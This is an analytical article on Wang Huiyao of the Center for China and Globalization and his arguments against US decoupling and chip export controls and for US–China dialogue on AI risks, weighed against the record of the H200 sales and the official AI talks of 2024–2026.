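# Wang Huiyao on US–China technology competition and AI cooperation

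## Who Wang Huiyao is and how he makes his case

Wang Huiyao, who publishes in English as Henry Huiyao Wang, is the founder and president of the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a think tank in Beijing. He argues that China and the United States should keep their technology ties, stop escalating restrictions on each other, and discuss the risks of artificial intelligence. He makes this case largely to foreign audiences, in newspaper columns, interviews and conference speeches.

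### From the trade ministry to a think tank

Wang came to AI from trade and diplomacy. According to *Competition is fine, but let's do it Olympic-style*, an interview in the Belgian magazine MO*, he entered university in Guangdong in 1977, the year Chinese universities reopened after the Cultural Revolution. He studied foreign policy and worked at the trade ministry (today's Ministry of Commerce), then left for Canada, where he took a doctorate and worked for several companies. He also represented the province of Québec in China and Hong Kong. He had thus worked on both sides of China's foreign trade, and that experience still shapes how he argues. When an interviewer asks about the American trade deficit, he talks first about which companies do the exporting.

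He founded CCG in 2008 with the scholar Mable Lu Miao. In 2015 the Chinese premier appointed him a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Hinrich Foundation's biography *Huiyao Wang (Henry)*. He no longer holds this advisory post, according to a CCG event notice in the newsletter Pekingnology that lists him as a former counsellor.

Wang also sits on the central committee of the Jiusan Society, one of the eight small parties that the Chinese Communist Party permits. In 2025 he told The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, that he is not a member of the Communist Party. But the eight parties accept the Communist Party's leadership and do not compete with it for power, so belonging to one does not make him an outsider or an opponent.

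### What CCG is for, and who pays

Wang told The Wire China that he set up CCG just after the Beijing Olympics because he wanted a think tank that connects China and the world. Its motto is "global vision for China, and China's wisdom for the world." He said its audience is basically policymakers in China, but also outside it.

Wang's English writing, such as a column in a Hong Kong newspaper, shows how he explains China to foreigners and what he asks of Washington. It is poor evidence of what he tells Chinese officials, which could well have a different emphasis.

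Wang said CCG's funding comes largely from the private sector, including businessmen, other non-government sources, some fundraising, and sponsorship from multinationals. He gave no sums and named no donors. Multinationals have a direct interest in open trade between the US and China. That is a reason to notice where his argument coincides with theirs, though it does not prove that they shape what he writes. He regards independent funding as the first condition of an independent think tank. He added that CCG hires its own staff, airs its hundred or so events a year without censorship, and has published more than a hundred books, also uncensored. Critics abroad dispute that CCG is independent of the Communist Party.

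The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) has private funding but also considerable official standing. In one of its publications, CCG says it belongs to a think tank alliance for the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure abroad, and is a founding member of an alliance that the Ministry of Finance set up for research on the United States. It is also designated as a research facility on talent under a coordinating group of the party's Central Committee. These ties don't contradict what Wang says about funding, but they do mean that "non-governmental" describes CCG's funding better than its affiliations.

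The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) says in its own profile that it has nearly 100 researchers and staff, with branches in Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere. It has special consultative status with the United Nations, which lets it take part in some UN meetings. AI is not one of its traditional subjects. *China Globalization Think Tank Foundation* (2024), a Beijing Municipal Government page about CCG, lists globalisation, global governance, trade, investment, migration, relations with the United States and several other fields, but not AI or technology. Readers can expect Wang to argue about how the two governments ought to behave, rather than explain how AI systems work or fail.

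### Four terms

Much of the debate that Wang joins turns on words that writers use loosely.

*Decoupling* means deliberately cutting trade, investment, research or technology ties between two economies. *De-risking* is the narrower policy of reducing dependence on another country in selected sensitive sectors while keeping other ties. *Export controls* are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. The most important of these goods in US–China relations are advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Track II dialogue* means policy talks between scholars, former officials and business people who do not speak for their governments.

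Suppose the United States puts a tariff on Chinese cars, requires a licence to sell a certain AI chip to China, and bans all technology trade with China.

The tariff is a tax on imports, so anyone willing to pay it can still buy the car. It is not an export control, and on its own it falls far short of decoupling.

The licence requirement is an export control. An American chip maker must apply to its own government for a licence before it ships, and officials may agree, refuse or attach conditions. Such a rule can serve a policy of de-risking because it restricts one sensitive product and leaves the rest of trade alone. But withholding a chip from China does not reduce American dependence on China. Finding a second supplier for an imported part would be a clearer example of de-risking.

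The total ban is decoupling, at least in technology. Much of the confusion between "decoupling" and "export control" starts because a government would probably enforce the ban with the same legal mechanisms as the licence. "Decoupling" describes how far someone means to go with export control as a tool.

US technology restrictions have many parts. *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman's report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, covers the Commerce Control List and the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports, and the committee that screens incoming foreign investment. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the Trump administration's decision to grant Nvidia licences for its H20 chip as a sharp break with the controls of the Biden years. In January 2026 the administration also lifted its ban on selling the more powerful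 H200 to Chinese buyers, subject to a 25 per cent charge on each sale. But licence rules alone don't determine how much trade takes place. A commentary in The Washington Times from around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing that May cited testimony by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that no sale had gone through and that Chinese policy was an obstacle.

Some writers reject the distinction between decoupling and de-risking. *Damage of US 'decoupling' or 'de-risking' from China goes beyond trade* (2023), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays a newspaper commentary that uses both words for the same harm. Wang sometimes comes close to this view. In *Henry Huiyao Wang on building mechanisms for managed interdependence*, a comment of May 2026, he groups decoupling, de-risking and strategic rivalry as the language of a period that is ending. But in the same piece he accepts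 that Washington will continue to have security concerns in certain sectors, and he asks for a standing body to specify which ones. So when he criticizes decoupling, he is not necessarily opposing every control.

Unlike the other three, Track II restricts nothing. Scholars from both countries might discuss which chips should need a licence and take ideas home, but unlike participants in official talks, they could not change the rule. In *Henry Huiyao Wang: stakes have never been higher for US-China cooperation*, a reprinted newspaper column, Wang describes the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A director general of the Chinese foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, and officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. More than two years then passed without a second round, as Xiao (2026) points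 out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, although Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue. Wang's own meetings with Americans belong to Track II. His years as a cabinet counsellor made him better connected than most participants but did not give him authority to negotiate.

### The record and what it can show

These are the main dated items:

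- **23 October 2023:** a welcome address at a forum of think tanks in Beijing.
- **May 2024:** Wang's column in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong daily, on cooperation over peace, climate and AI.
- **April 2025:** a delegation of Chinese scholars to the United States, which he led. The Wire China interviewed him in New York that year.
- **13 August 2025:** *China Can Help Trump and Putin End the War in Ukraine*, an op-ed in the American magazine Foreign Policy.
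- **February 2026:** a comment on great-power diplomacy to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster.
- **April 2026:** ten days of meetings in the United States.
- **May 2026:** Wang's comment before Trump's visit to Beijing, and *Henry Huiyao Wang: From Strategic Rivalry to Strategic Stability*, written after it.
- **24 September 2026:** the interview with MO*.
- **November 2026:** an Associated Press interview on the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, which appears in the index of Reletter's *CCG Update*.

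Wang's signed pieces are the best evidence of his views, because he chose the words and a reader can check the whole text. He times them to diplomatic meetings. The Ukraine op-ed came out two days before Trump met Putin in Alaska, and the two comments of May 2026 came out before and after a summit. Each piece is therefore partly an appeal to the people about to meet. AI usually gets a small share of the space. In the 2024 column it takes up two paragraphs, after peacekeeping and climate change, and he calls there for bilateral agreements on AI ethics and safety without saying what they would contain. A column like this is good evidence of what he wants but weak evidence of how he thinks it would work.

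Foreign readers often find these pieces in newsletters tied to CCG, his own institution. CCG hosts The East is Read, which reprinted the 2024 column and notes that CCG takes no position on the issues it raises. Pekingnology, which carried both May 2026 comments, is the work of Zichen Wang, a former Xinhua reporter who joined CCG in 2022 to run its international communications. Because of these ties, the texts are probably faithful, but their publication there doesn't show that an outside editor thought them worth printing. The second May comment, which contains the phrase "guardrails for guardrails," appears not to have been edited at all. The newsletters also carry many pieces by other people, and these aren't evidence of Wang Huiyao's opinions, even when the author works at CCG.

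Wang's interviews are looser than his columns and often more revealing, because the interviewer can object. The Wire China's reporter asked what China would do if other countries followed the American tariffs. "That won't happen," Wang said, then allowed that a few might. When the MO* interviewer suggested that China had become so successful that it was undermining globalisation, Wang defended China's record, then conceded, "you do have a point." He would probably have left both concessions out of a column. The quotations may not be his exact words, since The Wire China condensed and lightly edited its transcript and the English text of MO* is a translation from Dutch. His short comments to broadcasters are much less useful. He told CGTN that a day on which China held separate talks with Russia and the United States was historic and showed China's central and constructive role. That is a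 fair sample of what he will say on state television, but it does not show how he would answer a sceptic.

Wang is often the host of the conferences where he speaks. The Center for China and Globalization organised the October 2023 forum with the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, a state-backed body for unofficial diplomacy. The forum's supporters included the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and nearly 100 people attended from think tanks in more than 20 countries and regions. A welcome address to such an audience has to avoid offending anyone, but it can show which themes he thinks are safe to raise with all his guests. It also shows whom he can bring together, which may be more useful to know.

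When The Wire China asked Wang for recommendations, he named two books connected to his own dialogues. They were *Escaping Thucydides's Trap*, a dialogue with Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who gave that name to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, and *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* by Joseph Nye, who coined the term "soft power." The two scholars' fame lends weight to the conversations, but their views are evidence of Wang's only where he takes them up himself. He does so in his comment after the 2026 summit, where he credits Nye with observing that US–China relations move in cycles of tension and accommodation, then adds his own argument that a new cycle may be starting.

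Finally, Wang also makes his case through delegations. The April 2025 trip was the first to the United States by a Chinese think tank since Trump had announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, and the scholars met academics and business leaders. Going at that moment suggests that he means what he writes about keeping channels open. It is much harder to establish what the Americans said in return. After the 2026 trip, Wang reported that important people in American politics and business were "quietly exploring" a more pragmatic approach to China. He may well be right, but the meetings were private and he named none of the people, so the claim rests on his word. Those who agree to meet a visiting Chinese think tank are also likely to be friendlier to engagement than those who do not.

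## His argument against decoupling and tighter export controls

Wang makes his fullest case against cutting economic ties in a 2025 interview with The Wire China, where he argues mostly against tariffs and mentions AI chips in a single clause. He could be right that China will outlast the tariffs and still be wrong about chips, because tariffs deprive Chinese companies of customers, while export controls deprive them of suppliers. A Chinese carmaker that loses American buyers can look for others in Jakarta, but a Chinese AI developer that cannot buy Nvidia's chips needs another company that can make them.

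### Restrictions slow China only for a while

Wang mentioned AI chips in an answer about other countries copying the American tariffs. He said that if Washington forces them to, the United States will gradually lose its share of those markets to China. He said the pressure might slow China a bit in the short run, but not in the long run. He saw this happening "in every field: in AI chips, in green cars, in solar panels."

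Wang's explanation for cars and solar panels is that China sells them elsewhere, but he gives no mechanism for chips. The usual one is that a ban removes American competitors from the Chinese market and gives Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to invest. Some Americans argued this soon after the Biden administration introduced sweeping chip controls in October 2022. *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the controls a mistake that would speed up China's drive to make its own chips. But its aim was to preserve American leverage over Chinese AI, which is hardly Wang's goal.

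The strongest evidence against Wang concerns chipmaking machines. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) called controls on this equipment America's "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition. He worked on such controls in government and so has a stake in their success, but his figures are specific. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. A Chinese factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than a type of chip that first went on sale in 2004. China's most advanced factories were two manufacturing generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. China's best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one.

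McGuire also explains why chips are unlike solar panels, which China learned to make cheaply and in bulk. The most advanced lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, has more than 100,000 parts and makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML builds it, and ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years from matching it. Wang lists AI chips alongside solar panels as if the same thing would happen to both.

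The controls also have gaps. McGuire says China bought 90 of ASML's less advanced machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. *Balancing the Ledger*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds that the controls have limited China's access to essential equipment, but that China is investing more at home and American firms are losing market share and the revenue that pays for their research.

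Chinese AI developers have kept going despite a real shortage of American chips. China's premier and the chief executive of the AI company DeepSeek have both publicly named the shortage as a constraint, according to *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, a set of comments by three Council on Foreign Relations experts. Some developers use Chinese chips, which were taking over the home market by August 2026, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Every leading Chinese model also shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside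 China, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) from Technopolis News, a small online outlet.

Two of these three routes still depend on American hardware, so they show that Chinese firms can get around the controls but not that they can do without that hardware. Only the move to Chinese chips supports Wang directly, and the prices buyers pay for Nvidia servers suggest that Chinese chips are not yet as good. One of AsiaOne's anonymous sources said that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

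Wang and McGuire could both be right, because Wang puts no date on "the long run." They differ over whether the years before then matter. McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that two years is an eternity in AI, and that the leading models are already starting to show significant strategic capabilities. Wang does not address this in the interview, which leaves "only in the short run" a weak objection to chip controls, since a few years' delay may be all that their supporters want.

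### Each country should keep to its comparative advantage

Wang told The Wire China that the United States has deliberately left dirty, heavy manufacturing to concentrate on fields it dominates, such as biotech and AI. If China, India or Southeast Asia does the manufacturing, he said, "let's enjoy our comparative advantage." He was answering Trump's complaint that China had ripped America off, so he was again discussing tariffs.

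Comparative advantage is the principle that two countries gain from trade when each specialises in the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. Suppose an American worker can make four AI servers or four cars in a year, and a Chinese worker one server or three cars. The American is better at both, but the United States gives up one server for each car it makes, while China gives up only a third of a server. If one American moves from cars to servers and two Chinese workers move from servers to cars, the two countries together make two more servers and two more cars a year.

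The main objection to using this arithmetic against chip controls is that it counts the two extra servers as a gain even if they go to a weapons laboratory. McGuire lists autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic systems among the uses of advanced chips. Michael Horowitz, another of the Council on Foreign Relations experts, cites research showing that China's military is seeking Nvidia's chips. A government that fears those uses can accept everything Wang says about gains from trade and still refuse to sell the chips.

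The interviewer did not put this objection to him. The closest he came to answering it was in May 2026, when he made allowance for American security concerns in certain sectors. He conceded the principle but left open whether AI chips are one of those sectors.

The principle also poses a difficulty for Beijing. If the United States has the advantage in AI and China in manufacturing, it implies that China should buy American chips, at least for now. Yet in 2014 China adopted a national policy to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. American controls came years later, so they cannot have caused the plan, though they may well have made it more urgent.

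### The two sides need each other's talent

Wang counted a "big surplus" of talent from around the world among America's advantages, and said that 30 per cent of AI talent in the United States comes from China. He gave no source. The figure is hard to check because it depends on whether "from China" means birth, citizenship or a Chinese first degree, and whether "AI talent" means leading researchers or everyone who works in the field, and he specified neither. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in Fortune (2025) that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, but this does not settle the question because he was talking about people who had not left.

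Whatever the exact share, if a large part of America's AI workforce is Chinese, policies that drive those people away will hurt American laboratories. That is a good argument against restricting visas or joint research. It has much less force against chip controls, because a licence rule for processors does not stop a Chinese engineer from working in California. One American rule does restrict people directly, by barring US persons from servicing equipment at advanced chip factories in China. McGuire reports that it led American companies to stop all maintenance there. But that rule withholds American expertise that China depends on, and Wang describes only America's dependence on Chinese expertise.

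### Third countries will not pick sides

Wang expected few countries to copy the American tariffs. His main reason was that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, is close to China and depends on Chinese trade to prosper. He also said countries outside the G7 group of rich democracies account for 70 per cent of China's trade.

This is a reasonable argument about tariffs, which need many countries to join before they can isolate an exporter as large as China, but chip controls need very few. The Netherlands agreed in 2019 not to sell ASML's most advanced machines to China, and it and Japan later imposed substantial further controls, according to McGuire. The United States can also restrict firms whose governments have not agreed to controls. Its rules cover foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain American parts or a chip made with American equipment, as nearly all do, though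 33 allied countries are exempt.

Even so, the allies have only partly sided with the United States. Their companies still service machines in advanced Chinese factories and sell to customers that American firms are barred from supplying. Sales by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to those customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. McGuire criticizes this, but it fits Wang's view that countries with good business in China are slow to give it up.

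Southeast Asia now faces a version of the choice that Wang thought it would avoid. On 16 November 2026 Washington issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres serving Chinese customers remotely, Technopolis News reports. Data centres will have to certify that they have no such customers or turn to other chipmakers, and Nvidia risks losing business in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Because companies make this choice, governments in the region can still say that they have not chosen.

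### War would destroy both, so they must coexist

"We cannot afford to have a war," Wang said. He argued that a hot war would destroy both countries and the world, so that option "is not there." Once people realise this, he said, they will have to sit down and find a way to coexist. He was speaking about the whole relationship, not tariffs or chips in particular.

Few supporters of export controls would dispute that such a war would be a catastrophe, and some support the controls because they fear one. Horowitz describes the Biden administration's effort to keep its technological lead alongside its pursuit of military capabilities meant to deter an attack on Taiwan. On that view, the lead helps to prevent the war. Wang could answer that the controls create hostility that makes war more likely, and he does warn in the interview that a "cold war mentality" could lead to a real one. That causal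 claim needs its own evidence. The danger of war is a reason for the two governments to talk, but it is also compatible with many restrictions on chips.

### What he would do instead

Wang dismissed the charge that China produces more than markets can absorb, saying that the world spends $1.8 trillion a year on green energy and needs to spend $4.8 trillion. When the reporter replied that cheap exports can be good for the climate and still put local industries out of business, Wang proposed joint ventures, joint production and co-investment "rather than a trade war." Chinese carmakers would build factories in Europe or, if the political climate improved, in the United States. When asked whether Chinese companies would hand over technology as part of this, Wang said he thought so, since they are business-minded and want large markets, just as BMW and Volkswagen did.

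The proposal makes sense for electric cars, because China has technology that others want and a factory in Germany would employ Germans. In advanced chips, the technology is mostly in American, Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese hands, so a joint venture would move it towards China, which the controls are meant to prevent. Wang's own example is awkward for him here. German cars once flooded China, he said, and "now China is coming up." Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third of the Council on Foreign Relations experts, expects Beijing to do much the same with American chips by buying them, learning from them and then doing without them.

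### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200, which is used to train and run AI models, is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. The chips are made in Taiwan and shipped to the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent import duty before being exported to China under licence.

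Supporters of controls expected a surge in H200 exports. McGuire thought Nvidia might ship three million of the chips in 2026, which would at least triple the computing power that China could add at home that year and could help its developers close the gap with American labs. Albergotti (2025) reported in *With chip exports the US China AI race will go global* that executives at those labs expected new Chinese competition around the world. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule capped exports at half of American sales. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the cap at about 890,000 chips and still predicted a serious boost to Chinese AI. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, agreed that the sales would help China in the short term but saw no sign that they would change its push for its own technology.

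Wang gave his interview before the decision, so any prediction has to come from his general argument, which supports two different ones. China should have bought the chips readily if each country keeps to its comparative advantage, but the offer came too late to matter much if restrictions only push China to become self-sufficient.

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but the Chinese government held most of them back. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit, Beijing banned imports of some Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*. By July it was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and was still focused on self-sufficiency. That month an American commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China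 or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August.

In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping them. She did not say why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, while even the year-earlier street price works out at roughly $38,000 a chip, server included. Either Nvidia had not booked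 most of the stockpile as sales that quarter, or the count of 600,000, which comes from two anonymous sources, is too high.

The surge has not come, so McGuire's forecast of what three million chips would do remains untested. Tang and Tran's forecast has held up best. For Wang the result is mixed. Beijing's refusal fits his claim that pressure pushes China towards its own products, and Liu similarly writes that American restrictions forced China to speed up its self-reliance. But the companies' demand for the H200 shows that the slowdown had still not ended four years after the first controls. The episode also goes against the picture of China as willing to keep ties and Washington as cutting them, since Washington had allowed the sales for a fee and Beijing blocked most of them.

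### China's own export controls

Wang does not mention China's own export controls in the interview, although they were already part of the dispute when he spoke. A public statement by him on rare earths is also hard to find. On 3 December 2024, one day after new American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and superhard materials to the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Two months later, China responded to new American tariffs by restricting exports of tungsten, indium and several other minerals.

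In October 2025 China went much further, with rules on rare earths, metals used in products such as magnets and chipmaking equipment. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls*, the rules required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export products containing more than 0.1 per cent of certain rare earths, and banned exports for military use abroad by default. China would review exports for making advanced chips case by case, using technical thresholds that Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* found almost identical to the American ones. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that export controls have become a contest of leverage in which each side can hurt the other.

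China's commerce ministry defended its rare earth export controls in May 2026, saying that it applies them according to law and reviews compliant applications for civilian use, as Xinhua's *China implements export controls on rare earths in line with laws* (2026) reports. Wang does not make this defence in the interview.

In the interview, he warns only Washington about the effects of restrictions, but his reasoning ought to apply to Chinese restrictions as well. If cutting off a rival slows it only briefly and then drives it to find other suppliers, Chinese exporters will eventually lose the American market because of China's mineral controls.

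## His call for US–China dialogue and shared rules on AI

Wang has called for US–China cooperation on AI in print since at least May 2024, usually in a few sentences of a column on a broader topic. He consistently calls for the two governments to talk, but he is vaguer about what they should agree on and does not explain how either would verify that the other was complying.

### The May 2024 column

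Wang published *Stakes have never been higher for US-China cooperation* in the South China Morning Post shortly after the first official AI talks in Geneva. The column mostly lists what he thinks the two countries should work on together, starting with peace, then climate change, AI, and reform of the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

Wang wants the two countries to work together on international norms and standards for developing and deploying AI, and he thinks bilateral agreements on AI ethics and safety protocols could reduce the risks. He does not say what the norms would require, which institution would write them, or what the safety protocols would contain. His climate proposals are more specific. He names the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, and suggests joint funding for renewable energy research and technical help for developing countries.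 Climate diplomacy already had treaties, though, while official US–China diplomacy on AI had so far consisted of one meeting.

Grouping AI with climate change also makes the problem look easier than it is. If China burns less coal, the United States benefits and loses nothing. But a government may want its own army to have the same AI system it fears terrorists will get, and a country that slows down for safety may fall behind a rival that does not. Wang appeals to the two powers' "shared moral responsibility", but this leaves open what either should do when caution would put it at a disadvantage.

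### His later statements

Wang writes even less about AI in his 2025 columns. In March, in *China is ready to be an anchor*, he cited that year's AI summit in Paris, where China, the European Union and dozens of other countries agreed to a pact that the United States and Britain did not join. He used it as evidence that the world now has three centres of power, and did not discuss the pact's terms. His April column, *In a globalised world, the US and China must build bridges*, lists AI among overlapping interests, along with Ukraine, Palestine, climate change and global health.

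Early in 2026, Wang turned to institutions in *It's time for global governance to reflect the new realities*, where he counted AI among the problems facing an international order built for "steel, grain and territorial sovereignty." He wanted UN agencies modernised to deal with digital governance, and argued that international institutions should move from making rules to implementing them. The second proposal was hard to apply to AI because the rules he had asked for in 2024 did not yet exist.

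Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Wang wrote that AI was "too consequential to be excluded from top-level discussion" and urged both countries to prioritize preventing an AI arms race. He wanted meetings between the two presidents to encourage more routine channels, which could help regulate AI, among other things. In June, he wrote in *Trump has buried liberal world order* that a dialogue on the global governance of AI was "one priority" for the two powers, citing the use of AI as a weapon, its misuse, and the upheaval it could bring to daily life.

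Wang asked for less in 2026 than in 2024, mainly a dialogue rather than norms, standards and agreements. This was probably because official talks had lapsed in between, and restarting them had become an aim in itself. But by June the two presidents had already agreed to restart talks, and Wang did not say what the dialogue should produce.

### What he means by cooperation

Suppose both governments fear that criminals will get hold of a powerful AI model. They could hold regular talks where officials share what their experts have seen. They could coordinate national measures, with each government using its own laws to make its companies guard their models against theft. Or they could accept binding rules, perhaps with an international body to inspect laboratories in both countries. Talks require little of either government, and either can walk out of them, whereas inspections would let outsiders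 into the laboratories that each country most wants to keep secret.

Wang clearly calls for US–China talks. The bilateral agreements he proposes on "safety protocols" could be a form of coordinated national measures, but he does not say what either government would have to do at home. The international norms and standards he proposes are closer to common rules, but he does not say whether they should be binding. He does not call for a new international AI body in these columns.

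He can be much more specific about trade. In the May 2026 comment he proposed one standing board for trade and another for investment. He also wants to restore the World Trade Organization's core functions, and he praises the interim arrangement that lets members keep settling disputes while its appeals body is paralysed. He therefore knows what makes an international rule work, but he suggests no forum or complaints procedure for AI. In these columns he doesn't discuss testing models before release, verifying that countries keep their promises, or penalising those that break them.

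Other Chinese scholars are more specific in public than Wang, so political caution alone probably doesn't explain his lack of detail. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue on the May summit, collects several of their proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint exercises that simulate AI-related emergencies, and a way to communicate about incidents, since one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents and methods of red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Wang may leave such details to others because his background is in trade and diplomacy.

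### What the two governments have done

The Geneva talks of May 2024 began badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Wang's column offers some support: a diplomat responsible for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, while both American leaders held technology posts. About the discussions themselves, Wang reported only that the delegations discussed how they managed AI risks and stressed that AI should be beneficial, safe and equitable.

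Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, views the meeting more favorably in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), writing that it made AI a standing item in government dialogue. Later in 2024, during the long gap before the next round, the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. AI Safety in China credits this agreement to the Geneva dialogue.

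At the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The official Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover.

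Wang called for top-level discussion of AI just before the summit, but there is no direct evidence that his comment influenced the decision. The idea was already familiar in Chinese policy circles. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

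Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported AI talks alongside consultations on trade, and described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Diplomats use such words after most meetings, so they don't show much about what was agreed. Press reports that month also described a channel for AI incidents and a further round planned for November. The channel would be the most practical result so far if officials use it, and it is closer to Xiao's earlier proposal than to anything in Wang's columns.

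Xi visited Washington a few days later. He told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the meeting in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further and asked for joint discussion of "globally-applicable rules and standards", Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. Wang Huiyao had asked for something similar in 2024.

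At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Published results of the round of talks planned for that month are hard to find. The two governments have therefore taken up Wang's smaller request, for talks, but Trump has refused the larger one, for shared rules.

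### Whether talks can work without verification

Many observers doubt that the talks will achieve much. Before the Washington summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement on AI. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments that each see the other as the problem. If the two governments don't trust each other, they have little reason to rely on promises they can't verify.

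How much the two sides need to trust each other depends on what they are trying to do. If American officials warn their Chinese counterparts that criminals have found a way to make chatbots give instructions for a weapon, Chinese engineers can immediately test the trick on their own models, without having to trust the Americans. But if China promises not to train a certain kind of military AI, the United States has no similar way to check, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside just like one training a translation program.

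MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical best practices and advise against anything like an arms-control treaty. The exchange would cover only shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls from the talks and have each government send technical experts as well as senior officials. This approach would avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks and would not need the global rules that Trump opposes. It would not fully solve the problem of trust, because each side could still keep quiet about its worst accidents.

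The objection therefore only slightly weakens Wang's call for regular talks, but it is a serious problem for his hope of avoiding an arms race, because he does not explain how each country could verify what the other is doing. Countries race because each fears that the other is secretly ahead, and talks will not calm that fear unless they give each a way to check.

Wang argues briefly that rivals can manage a shared danger through dialogue without settling their other disputes. In May 2026 he wrote that the United States and China "need not agree on everything" to see that a world in which they do not discuss AI risks is unsafe. This is a better argument than his 2024 one, which put more weight on moral responsibility and on building trust through student and academic exchanges. It also fits his broader premise that the two countries have to coexist.

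Some evidence supports him. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have long run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments saw that AI could make an unintended escalation more likely. The dialogue shows that Americans and Chinese can keep talking through bad periods, but it is much harder to establish whether the talks have made either country's AI safer.

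Wang's best example comes from drugs policy. In his April 2025 column he wrote that American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by 33 per cent in the year to October 2024, after the two countries increased their cooperation, and he saw room for similar work on other problems. The timing does not prove that cooperation caused the fall. Even if cooperation did cause it, the comparison with AI is weak, because nobody can count the AI attacks that a dialogue prevented the way health officials count drug deaths.

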